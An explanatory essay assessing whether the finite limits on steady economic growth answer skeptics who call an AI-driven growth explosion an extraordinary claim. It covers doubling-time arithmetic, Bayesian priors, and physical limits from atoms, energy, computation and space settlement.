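# The reply to singularity skeptics that steady growth cannot continue forever either

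## What do skeptics mean when they call a growth explosion extraordinary?

A growth explosion is a hypothetical event in which something that has been growing slowly, such as world economic output, starts to grow many times faster and does so for long enough to transform the world. Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one. Skeptics call this an extraordinary claim and ask for extraordinary evidence. One of the defenders' replies starts from the fact that ordinary growth cannot go on forever either. Whether that reply works depends on what the skeptics mean by "extraordinary", which is easy to miss without some arithmetic about growth and a little probability.

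### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually state growth as a percentage per year. An economy growing at 2% produces 102 units of goods and services for every 100 it produced the year before, and the next year's 2% applies to the 102. Because the increases compound, an economy growing at a constant percentage doubles in the same number of years whatever its size. Doubling takes about 35 years at 2% and a little over two and a half years at 30%. Over a century, 2% growth multiplies output by about seven, while 30% growth multiplies it by about 250 billion.

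In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky used 2% a year as a decent guess for growth in the most developed economies. The world economy grows somewhat faster because poorer countries are catching up. Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defends the idea that a growth explosion may be coming.

Steady growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, also called exponential growth. An economy growing at 2% a year is growing exponentially, even though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". In linear growth, the quantity gains the same amount each year, so the percentage rate falls as the total rises. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows.

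*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, describes all of these cases with one equation, $dA/dt = kA^r$. Here $A$ is the quantity, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $r$ measures how strongly the speed of growth depends on the current size of $A$. Growth is linear when $r = 0$, exponential when $r = 1$, and hyperbolic when $r$ is above 1. The table compares three quantities that each take 35 years to double for the first time, with $r = 2$ for the hyperbolic one.

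| Years needed to go from | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 525 |
| Exponential | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 140 |
| Hyperbolic | 35 | 17.5 | 8.75 | 4.4 | about 66 |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 35 + 17.5 + 8.75 and so on never adds up to more than 70. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before year 70, where the curve goes to infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word.

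Hardly anyone expects hyperbolic growth to actually reach infinity. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the usual view is that growth may follow a hyperbola for a long time before some limit slows it, just as a process that later levels off often grows exponentially at first. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity, for instance when each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time. So skeptics cannot rule out an explosion just by pointing out that nothing real becomes infinite. The disagreement is about how steep the growth gets and how long it stays that steep.

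### The singularity hypothesis

The best-known explosion claim concerns machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad states it in three parts, following a scheme from *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012). Anyone who proposes a singularity hypothesis picks out a quantity and predicts that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

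In Thorstad's version, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. The mechanism comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would therefore be better than humans at designing machines. The machine it designed would be better still, and so on.

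Whether growth counts as accelerating depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, since both are doublings, but it equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, because the amount added each year increases while the percentage stays the same. This is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Most writers on the subject have therefore assumed faster growth, usually hyperbolic growth, which accelerates on either measure.

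In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom models how such a curve could arise. In his model, the speed at which a system improves is the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, because the system does more and more of the work on itself, and that difficulty falls in the same proportion. When the system's intelligence doubles, the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, so it improves four times as fast, much as in the bottom row of the table.

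On Bostrom's numbers, as Thorstad reports them, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so the nine after the first take little more than ten months in total. Bostrom gave a wider range for the step from human-level to radically superhuman machines. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he thought it would likely take between minutes and years, but allowed that it might take decades or longer.

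The discontinuity determines how far the growth has to go. Some of the defenders whom Thorstad cites say it would take machines at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. People might then live on as digital copies of themselves, on the hopeful accounts, or machines could wipe out humanity at will, on the grim ones.

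### "Extraordinary" as a low prior

Thorstad responds to a claim this large with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. An extraordinary claim, in Thorstad's sense, is "implausible, which is to say that it has low prior probability". A claim's prior probability is the probability someone gives it before weighing the specific evidence for it.

That definition concerns a claim's prior probability, not how dramatic the event would be. A total solar eclipse is dramatic, yet astronomers can predict the next one with near certainty. It would be dull to claim that a particular seven-digit number will win next week's lottery, but the claim's prior is tiny. The two senses are easy to confuse for a growth explosion, because it would certainly be dramatic and Thorstad also thinks it improbable.

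Thorstad considers a growth explosion improbable because it requires unusually high growth rates and, above all, requires them to last. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of the century it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically. A 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if the hyperbolic trend continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity hypothesis must show that machine intelligence will keep growing fast while it rises by many orders of magnitude, not just that it is growing fast now.

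Population is a single case, and Thorstad picked it because the curve flattened. It illustrates the danger of extending a steep curve, but we can't infer from it how often steep curves flatten or how high they get first. Thorstad also doesn't give a number for the prior.

Thorstad argues that it is not enough for a growth explosion to be physically possible, for present evidence to fail to rule it out, or for a few suggestive considerations to favor it. Defenders owe "many excellent reasons", and Thorstad thinks it right to give the hypothesis low credence until they supply them. The paper then adds four specific grounds for doubt, such as that good ideas tend to become harder to find, but the demand for extraordinary evidence does not depend on them.

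### The economic form of the objection

Thorstad confines the argument to machine intelligence and sets aside weaker claims about the economy. One of the clearest statements of the economic objection comes from Karnofsky, who ends up rejecting it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to explain why people often find predictions of AI-driven upheaval "too wild", and suggests that they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the prediction look very unlikely. For example, when a founder announces that a startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the huge number of startups that never became anything like it. The listener therefore starts with a low prior, and the founder has to explain what makes this startup different.

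Skeptics compare a growth explosion with the historical record. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years. AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology would imply a much faster rate, possibly 100% a year or more, and the world, as Karnofsky puts it on the skeptics' behalf, "simply doesn't change that fast". Skeptics also argue that if an explosion were coming, growth should already be picking up. In 2021, Karnofsky's imagined skeptic could say that it was stagnating, at least in the most developed economies.

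Karnofsky calls this perspective reasonable and says it makes him especially skeptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier, but it does not persuade him about the century as a whole.

The economic objection targets a less exotic claim than Thorstad's objection does. Karnofsky takes his definition of explosive growth from a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy: the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. That is roughly ten times the usual pace, but it need not be hyperbolic, and it does not require machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. A skeptic about the singularity hypothesis could consistently take the possibility of explosive growth seriously. The economic objection also rests on two centuries of fairly regular growth, which economists can measure, while Thorstad relies on a broader sense of how growth processes tend to go.

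### How a prior meets evidence

A low prior is only a starting point. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, fixes how far a given piece of evidence should move it, and the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

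posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true after considering the evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as how far the claim "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Evidence then turns up that is ten times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it is not, which is a Bayes factor of 10. The skeptic's odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. That is a large increase, but the skeptic still thinks an explosion is unlikely and would need a Bayes factor of 99 to reach even odds. Someone who started at 1 in 5 and agrees about the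 strength of the evidence would move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%, so the two disagree only because of their different starting probabilities.

An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence in the sense that the evidence must be strong enough to overcome the claim's initial implausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains the maxim this way, and gives medical diagnosis as an example of where the prior might come from. A doctor who wonders whether a patient has some disorder can start from how common it is among people like that patient. Nobody has a population of comparable worlds in which to count growth explosions, so the skeptic has to get the prior from somewhere else. In both versions of the objection, the prior comes from how growth usually behaves, so it depends heavily on what "usually" covers.

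The reply, which draws on Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*, challenges that starting point. Growth of a few percent a year cannot last for many more thousands of years, so every long-run future breaks with the familiar pattern, whether growth slows, explodes or collapses. An explosion is therefore no more extraordinary than the alternatives, and skeptics are not justified in demanding special evidence for it alone.

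## How does the reply go, and what does it claim?

Karnofsky begins *This Can't Go On* with two charts of the world economy. One, called "Business As Usual", starts in about 1950 and has a logarithmic vertical axis, so growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. The economy's line is roughly straight, and a dotted line extends it into the future at the same slope. The other chart, which shares the essay's title, starts in about 5000 BC. Its line is jagged and gets steeper until it is almost vertical, and several dotted lines lead from its end to different futures.

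Both charts use the same historical data, but the years since 1950 take up only about 1% of the longer one. Growth of a few percent a year looks normal on the short chart because that chart shows nothing else. The same growth appears on the long chart as a spike lasting a couple of centuries, after thousands of years of much slower growth.

The dotted lines are projections, which Karnofsky says are rough and meant to be visually suggestive. The longer record doesn't prove that growth must leave its present path, because a young regime can still last a long time. Karnofsky needs a separate argument about physical limits to show that it must.

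### The argument in steps

Karnofsky does not number the steps of the argument. With its conclusion about extraordinary claims spelled out, the reply goes roughly like this:

1. Skeptics call a growth explosion extraordinary because they treat steady growth of a few percent a year as the default.
2. Steady growth at that rate cannot last another 10,000 years.
3. The future therefore holds an explosion, stagnation or a collapse.
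4. Each of these differs sharply from the present.
5. An explosion is therefore no more extraordinary than the alternatives.

Step 1 is a fair account of the economic objection. Karnofsky describes the view he argues against in much the same way in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*.

Step 1 does not describe Thorstad, whose doubts come from the many times fast growth has run into limits and slowed. Pointing out that growth has limits only strengthens those doubts. Defenders have other answers to such critics. *Rebooting the singularity*, for example, separates a weaker form of the singularity hypothesis from a stronger one and offers evidence that progress in machine learning could support fast growth.

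Step 2 rests on a calculation that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. We assume for now that the calculation is right.

By stagnation in step 3, Karnofsky means that the economy reaches a maximum size and growth essentially stops, including cases where growth fades gradually. In an explosion, the economy doubles every year, or even every week or hour. A collapse is a catastrophe after which growth never returns to today's level, with human extinction as the extreme case.

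Karnofsky leaves the list open by adding that something else might happen. One of his dotted lines zigzags, because growth at today's rate could continue for longer if centuries of growth alternated with centuries of decline. Leaving the list open makes step 3 hard to deny, but it also means the step doesn't indicate how likely each future is.

An explosion could also be followed by stagnation. On Karnofsky's figures, an economy that doubled every year could keep going for at most about 250 years before it hit the same limits, and one that doubled every month could last about 20 years. If the limits are real, growth must eventually slow or stop whether or not an explosion comes first, so the limits alone give no reason to expect an explosion.

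Karnofsky thinks an explosion is more likely than a gradual fade into stagnation because the long-run chart shows growth accelerating. That is an argument from history, and someone could accept that growth has limits and still reject it.

### Hanson's different use of the limits

The economist Robin Hanson published an earlier version of the calculation in 2009, and Karnofsky cites it as his starting point. Hanson was trying to show that incomes must eventually fall.

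Bryan Caplan, another economist, quoted the prediction on Econlib (2009). Median world income was then about five times subsistence level and rising. Hanson attributed the rise to the economy growing faster than anyone could add well-trained people. He argued that this could not go on for another ten thousand years, because people would eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and the speed of light would limit how quickly they could reach more atoms. Once the economy grows more slowly than the population can, income per person may start to fall. For instance, if output grew by 0.1% a year and the population by 1%, income per person would halve in under 80 years.

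Caplan objected that "Economics is about value, not matter". He asked why growth couldn't continue forever in simulated worlds if people come to accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones. In *Limits to growth*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2009) answered with the arithmetic about atoms and concluded that economic growth rates must fall below feasible population growth rates within the next million years.

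Caplan found Hanson's gloom strange, because Hanson had also speculated that the economy might start doubling every few days within a few decades. But the two predictions are compatible, since an economy can grow explosively first and reach its limits later. Hanson took the limits as a reason to expect slow growth in the very long run, and the post doesn't discuss burdens of proof. Karnofsky used the same kind of arithmetic against people who expect growth to carry on as usual.

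### Improbable, unlike the present, or momentous

Whether step 5 follows depends on what "extraordinary" means. Thorstad uses the word to mean improbable, but people also use it to mean momentous or unlike the present.

An event can be extraordinary in one of these ways but not the others. The Sun's burning out will be unlike anything humans have seen, yet it is almost certain to happen. A close election can matter greatly to a country even if neither result is unlikely and life looks much the same the next morning.

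If steps 2 to 4 hold, the distant future will be unlike the present. This doesn't answer the skeptics' objection that an explosion is improbable, because futures that are equally unlike the present can have very different probabilities. A 40-year-old clerk who has worked in the same office for ten years won't still be working there in 2150. Retiring, changing careers and becoming an astronaut would all be sharp breaks with the clerk's present routine, but nobody would consider them equally likely.

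Some skeptics about explosive growth already accept that the future will be unlike the present. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts a radically different future with faster scientific and technological progress, but it treats the difficulty of keeping a frontier economy growing at even 3% a year as a reason to doubt that much higher rates are plausible. Its readers can accept all of step 4 and still think explosive growth is unlikely.

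It is just as easy to mistake an important scenario for a probable one. One argument for paying special attention to high-growth futures is that more may be at stake in them. The writer Magnus Vinding doubts that they deserve much greater priority. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding 2021) argues that even if they do, this should not change "the bare epistemic credence we assign different scenarios". It can make sense to prepare for an unlikely event because it would matter so much, but preparing for it doesn't make it more likely.

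### "All possible views are wild"

The same ambiguity affects a companion essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. In it, Karnofsky defends the view that AI could set off a productivity explosion by 2100 and that civilization could then begin to spread through the galaxy. He calls this view "wild" because it implies that people alive today happen to live at a very special time. For years, he writes, that implication was probably his biggest reason for doubting such claims.

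Karnofsky answers that the alternatives to his view are wild too. A "conservative" might expect expansion through the galaxy to take 500 years, or even 100,000. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, the gap between that view and Karnofsky's is less than a pixel wide, and both place us very near the start of an enormous expansion. A "skeptic" thinks that humans and their descendants will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many ways the skeptic could be right and gives them a combined probability of more than 50%, but he still thinks it would take "wild" confidence to rule expansion out.

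The timeline works much like the chart that starts in 5000 BC. On a scale of billions of years, 2100 and a date 100,000 years from now look identical, but they are very different answers for someone asking about this century. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive today. He also uses "wild" to mean that we live at a special time when he applies it to the conservative, and something closer to "overconfident" when he applies it to the skeptic.

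In a 2021 forum discussion of *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked what its argument had to do with probability. He was defending the common suspicion that people who conclude they live at the most consequential time in history are more likely to be mistaken than right. He pointed out that quantum mechanics is also wild, and that its truth does little to weaken this suspicion.

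Paul Christiano replied that the wildness matters if it concerns our place in time. Anyone who already accepts that we live at a very unusual time needs only a small step to accept that it is the most consequential one. A skeptic should therefore look for a mistake in the argument that the time is unusual, which Christiano thought would probably mean denying that the stars are real or that humans could ever reach them.

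Garfinkel then turned this into a calculation. Suppose a reasonable person gives a 20% chance that the most consequential century in history will fall within the next 10,000 years. If it does, the chance that it is this century might be about 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, which is well above the prior someone would get by treating this century as one among all the centuries humans might ever live through.

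Karnofsky said this sounded right to him. He also agreed that a reasonable person could find the conservative view significantly more attractive because it is less wild. He asked only that nobody impose "an inordinate burden of proof" on moving from that view to his.

Garfinkel's numbers are illustrative, and they concern the most consequential century rather than explosive growth. But they show how a long-run argument can greatly raise a prior and still leave it low. At 0.2%, the odds are 1 to 499, so evidence would need a Bayes factor of about 500 to make them even.

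### How much the reply claims

The reply comes in stronger and weaker versions:

- **Weak:** steady growth is not a permanent default.
- **Middle:** nobody should dismiss a growth explosion on the basis of the recent trend alone.
- **Strong:** an explosion is as probable as continued steady growth.

The weak version follows directly from step 2, and a skeptic can accept it without giving up much. The strong version doesn't follow from the premises. Giving every future on the list an equal probability would make the answer depend on how the list divides them. If the list is explosion, stagnation and collapse, explosion gets one third. If stagnation is split into a sudden stop and a gradual fade, explosion gets one quarter, although nothing about the world has changed.

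Karnofsky defends the middle version. In an August 2021 essay on the burden of proof, he argued that predicting transformative AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. Vinding objected in a forum discussion that the essay did not address the strongest reasons for doubting a growth explosion. Karnofsky replied that, based on current economic trends alone, he would put the chance of an explosion this century far below 50%, perhaps 5% to 10%. But he thought the trends were not strong enough evidence against an explosion to justify heavily discounting separate estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

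Vinding thought the trends counted for more than that. He pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate had fallen from around 6% a year to around 3%, and that progress in computer hardware was slowing. He thought reasons like these created a fairly high burden of proof.

Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown in growth was important and said he would have written his essays very differently without it. His analysis of AI itself took him above 50%, though not dramatically above. Someone who starts at between 5% and 10% needs a Bayes factor of between 9 and 19 to reach even odds. The evidence about AI would have to be strong to justify that, though much less strong than for someone who starts at 1 in 100 and needs a factor of 99. The two disagreed about how much the trends should count against an explosion this century, but neither was arguing that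 steady growth can last forever.

Karnofsky took the same position in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He couldn't see how anyone would put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one third. He cited estimates of how much computing power such AI would need, expert surveys, a forecasting site and extrapolations of economic growth. He added that other ways of looking at the question were "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof".

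### Steady growth until 2100 fits every premise

Even the middle version needs more than the five steps, because a trend that must end someday can still be an excellent guide to the next few decades. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year until a few centuries after 2100, then slowly levels off. By the end of this century it would be a little over four times its present size. Steps 2 to 4 would all be true, because steady growth would not have lasted 10,000 years, the economy would eventually have stagnated, and the stagnant world would be very different from today's. Yet nothing would have contradicted skeptics who had called an explosion this century improbable.

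The problem is that "default" in step 1 can mean either what growth will do forever or what to expect for the period in question unless there is evidence to the contrary. Step 2 rules out steady growth forever, but a skeptic about this century only needs it to be the default until 2100. Similarly, the clerk will very probably be at work next Monday, even though they will have left the office by 2150.

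Karnofsky compares humanity to passengers on a plane racing down a runway. The plane will soon run out of runway, so it must speed up further or stop, unless something else weird happens. By Karnofsky's own calculation, steady growth could continue for more than 8,000 years, so the analogy makes a change seem closer than it may be.

Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, reports that a common reaction from readers was "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" He answers that far more people may live in the distant future than in the next few generations, so the long run matters a great deal morally. He also thinks that most of us overestimate the stability of the way things have been for generations, and that a longer view might make us more open to strange possibilities.

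The moral reason has no bearing on how likely an explosion is. The point about stability does, because anyone who has trusted the present pattern too much should become less sure of it. But we can't tell from this point how much less sure to be about the next 75 years.

Karnofsky relies on other claims to argue that the change could come soon. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he first says that many people would find a galaxy-wide civilization plausible if we had 100,000 years to develop the technology. He then argues that it could come much sooner, because growth accelerated for much of history and could accelerate again if technology could copy or automate the work people do to grow the economy. A skeptic can dispute either claim without believing that steady growth will last forever.

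## How long could present growth continue?

The reply needs growth at today's pace to be impossible for another 10,000 years. Karnofsky, Hanson and several physicists defend claims like this by picking something finite, such as the atoms in the galaxy, and working out when steady growth would use it up. The arithmetic is the same each time. If a quantity can grow by a factor of $K$ before it hits its ceiling, and it grows by a fraction $g$ each year, it hits the ceiling after $T$ years, where

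$$T = \frac{\ln K}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the ceiling $K$, a large error in $K$ changes the date relatively little. At 2% a year a tenfold increase takes about 116 years, so an error of a factor of a million in $K$ shifts the date by only about 700 years. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it roughly doubles the time.

### Atoms

In Karnofsky's version, 8,200 years of 2% growth come to about 234 doublings, which multiply the economy by $3 \times 10^{70}$. He calculates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times the Sun's, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. This gives $5.4 \times 10^{69}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support about six of today's world economies.

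This count is too high, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, estimate the galaxy's mass at 1.5 trillion Suns and the share of ordinary matter at 6.5%, which leaves roughly $10^{68}$ atoms. Using their figure brings the date forward by less than 200 years. Changing the growth rate has a much larger effect. At 3% a year, the economy would reach the same size in about 5,500 years, and at 0.1% it would take more than 160,000 years.

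Hanson assumed faster growth in his 2009 post, with the economy doubling every 15 years (about 4.7% a year). After 10,000 years it would be $10^{200}$ times its present size. If it were spread over $10^{70}$ atoms, each atom would have to support $10^{130}$ of today's world economies, or $10^{140}$ people at today's standard of living. Even an economy that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of $10^{3010}$ in a million years.

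Vinding considers an earlier point on Hanson's curve in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017). After 3,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's living standard. He finds even that implausible, especially since people could reach only a tiny fraction of those atoms in that time.

### Energy and waste heat

Continued growth would run out of energy before it ran out of atoms. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated the energy limit in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, which Murphy rounded down to 2.3% because that rate gives a convenient tenfold increase every century. He started from the world's energy consumption at the time, 12 terawatts.

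On these assumptions, solar panels of 20% efficiency covering all the land on Earth would meet demand for 275 years. Perfect panels over the whole planet, oceans included, would meet it until year 400. If people then surrounded the Sun with panels and caught all its light, growth could continue until about year 1,350. The galaxy's other 100 billion stars would add only 1,100 years, because energy use grows tenfold each century.

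Nuclear fusion would not help for long. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. A power source on Earth as strong as the Sun would make the planet's surface hotter than the Sun's, since the Earth is so much smaller. The heat would become a problem well before that. In a later article, *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy calculated that waste heat alone would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

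Murphy doesn't predict any of this. He calls the assumptions deeply flawed and expects energy growth to slow along with population growth. Estimates of the heat limit also vary widely. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) assumes that people could survive at most 7 degrees of warming, and puts the limit within a few generations even at medium growth rates. But its estimates of the largest possible economy differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on the assumptions.

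These are limits on energy, and an economy can grow faster than its energy use. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, separate the two with a simple identity:

growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person grew by 1.73% and energy efficiency improved by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, and waste heat would take between 1,500 and 2,000 years to make the Earth uninhabitable. If energy use also stopped growing, income per person could still rise by 1.2% a year for as long as efficiency kept improving at its past rate.

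It may not keep improving at that rate, so Abbot and Malani also model where productivity comes from:

$$g_A = \alpha L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of productivity $A$, $L$ is the number of workers, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe how much innovation those workers produce. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. The results are extremely sensitive to $\beta$. The economy never reaches the heat limit if $\beta$ is 0.9, but it does so in under 200 years if $\beta$ is 1.1, and in under 100 years if $\beta$ is 2.5, the median estimate across the industries in one well-known study.

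Abbot and Malani get their short times by holding economic growth at its historical rate and letting energy use make up for any shortfall in productivity. They estimate that energy contributes only about 2% of output, so getting 1% more output from energy alone takes roughly 50% more energy. An economy with faltering productivity would surely just grow more slowly, so the early dates are better read as warnings that growth would slow than as forecasts of a boiling planet. Abbot and Malani use "never" to mean that waste heat probably won't hold growth back for at least a thousand years. Their optimistic cases therefore don't contradict Karnofsky, whose limit is eight times further away.

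All of this assumes that people stay on Earth and generate their power here. Moving industry into space would avoid the heat limit, but not the limit set by the Sun's output.

### Computing power

Computing power has grown much faster than the economy, so it would reach its limits earlier. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (1999), Lloyd calculated how much computing the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity would allow. One kilogram of matter, used perfectly, could perform $10^{51}$ operations per second on $10^{31}$ bits. Computers at the time performed about $10^{10}$ operations per second on $10^{10}$ bits. Lloyd put the gap at forty orders of magnitude, which would take about 250 years to close if performance doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. He described Moore's law as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and thought it highly unlikely to last that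 long.

Lloyd's limit applies to one kilogram of matter, so a civilization could get around it for a while by using more matter. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), considered everything a civilization could ever gather. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much energy and information anyone can collect, however long they wait. The paper concludes that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years for any civilization. At 18 months per doubling, 600 years would bring 400 doublings, an increase by a factor of about $10^{120}$.

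The table puts the calculations side by side.

| What grows | Growth rate | Ceiling or end point | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 400 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The Sun's whole output | 45 | 1,350 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | All the galaxy's stars | 81 | 2,450 |
| Computing power | Doubles every 2 years | One kilogram of matter, used perfectly | 133 | About 250 |
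| Computing power | Doubles every 18 to 24 months | All a civilization could ever gather | 300–400 | 600 |
| World output | 2% a year | Six of today's economies per atom | 234 | 8,200 |
| World output | Doubles every 15 years | $10^{130}$ of today's economies per atom | 667 | 10,000 |

The computing limits look close only because computing grows so fast. If the economy grew at 2% a year and its need for computing power grew in proportion, the 133 doublings in Lloyd's calculation would take about 4,700 years.

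### Settling space

Moving into space would give people more matter and energy, but they could not collect it fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Suppose that settlers leave the Earth in every direction at the speed of light, $c$, and immediately put everything they reach to use. After $t$ years they occupy a sphere of radius $ct$. If matter is spread evenly with density $\rho$, the mass available to them is

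$$M = \frac{4\pi}{3}\rho c^3 t^3$$

Mass therefore grows with the cube of time, and its growth rate, $\frac{1}{M}\frac{dM}{dt}$, is $3/t$. That is 3% a year after a century of expansion and 2% after 150 years. It falls to 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. The settlers gain more matter each year than the year before, but the gain is a shrinking percentage of what they already have.

Matter is unevenly distributed, as Sandberg and Manheim point out, so growth might briefly speed up when settlers reached a dense cluster of stars. The galaxy is also a fairly flat disc, and once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, available matter grows more like the square of time. Neither detail would allow steady 2% growth to continue. That would require faster-than-light travel or a way to keep getting more out of the same matter.

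### From matter to value

Economic growth has often consisted of getting more value out of the same matter, and Karnofsky's calculation already allows for a huge amount of this. The Earth contains about $10^{50}$ atoms. Suppose that today's economy uses all of them, and that the galaxy has $10^{20}$ times as many. If the value produced per atom never rose, 2% growth would use up the whole galaxy in about 2,300 years. For growth to last 8,200 years, value per atom would have to rise by a factor of about $10^{50}$, until a single atom produced more value than the entire Earth does now. So anyone who says that growth must stop around then is making a claim about how valuable a piece of matter can become.

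Caplan's objection about virtual goods is aimed at this claim, since a virtual palace, for example, needs no marble. In the same Econlib post, "Virtual Cornucopia", he added that nobody would care whether a simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

Economists' definition of output supports him up to a point. Abbot and Malani describe gross domestic product (GDP) as a non-physical quantity, calculated by multiplying the goods and services an economy produces by their prices. They illustrate this with an imaginary country, Simplexia, which uses a fixed area of land to produce housing and entertainment. Taller buildings provide more housing on the same land, and television lets one stage entertain far more people. GDP can also rise if people switch to whichever product yields more value per square meter.

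The real economy has done this with some resources but not others. Global land use grew by 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85%. But aluminum use grew by 4.58% a year, faster than output.

### What real GDP would measure after 8,000 years

The familiar 2% is growth in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation. To measure it over long periods, statisticians compare each year with the one before and multiply the results together. They can't compare today's goods directly with those of 1826, because nobody could buy an antibiotic or a phone then. Each year's growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity of every good, weighted by its share of spending.

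If the list of goods never changed, real GDP could never grow by a larger factor than the fastest-growing good, because real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good. Physical limits on the quantity of each good would then limit GDP too, but new goods let GDP grow past that limit.

Suppose that people spend a tenth of their income on a new kind of entertainment, and that its quantity grows by 20% a year for a century. It increases about 80-million-fold and alone adds 2% a year to real GDP. Then it reaches its physical limit. People keep enjoying as much of it, but it becomes so cheap that they spend almost nothing on it, and they spend that tenth of their income on another new good. After 82 such goods and 8,200 years, real GDP has grown by a factor of $3 \times 10^{70}$, although no single good has grown by more than a factor of about $10^8$.

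I don't know of any physical law that forbids this, though it may well be impossible for other reasons, such as people running out of ideas or no longer caring about novelties. People in that world also wouldn't have to consider their lives $10^{70}$ times as good as ours. The chain compares each year only with the next, and the result needn't agree with a direct comparison of the first and last years. The two agree only if, roughly, tastes stay the same and getting richer doesn't in itself change how people divide up their spending.

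Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* answers by assuming "2% really real growth", meaning that whatever is valuable about the world's annual output today, there will be 2% more of it each year. It leaves to another debate whether growth could continue in some more "fake" sense. Real growth in this sense is a sensible thing to care about, but the record that skeptics extend into the future comes from statisticians' chained index of output, and Karnofsky's limit doesn't strictly apply to that index.

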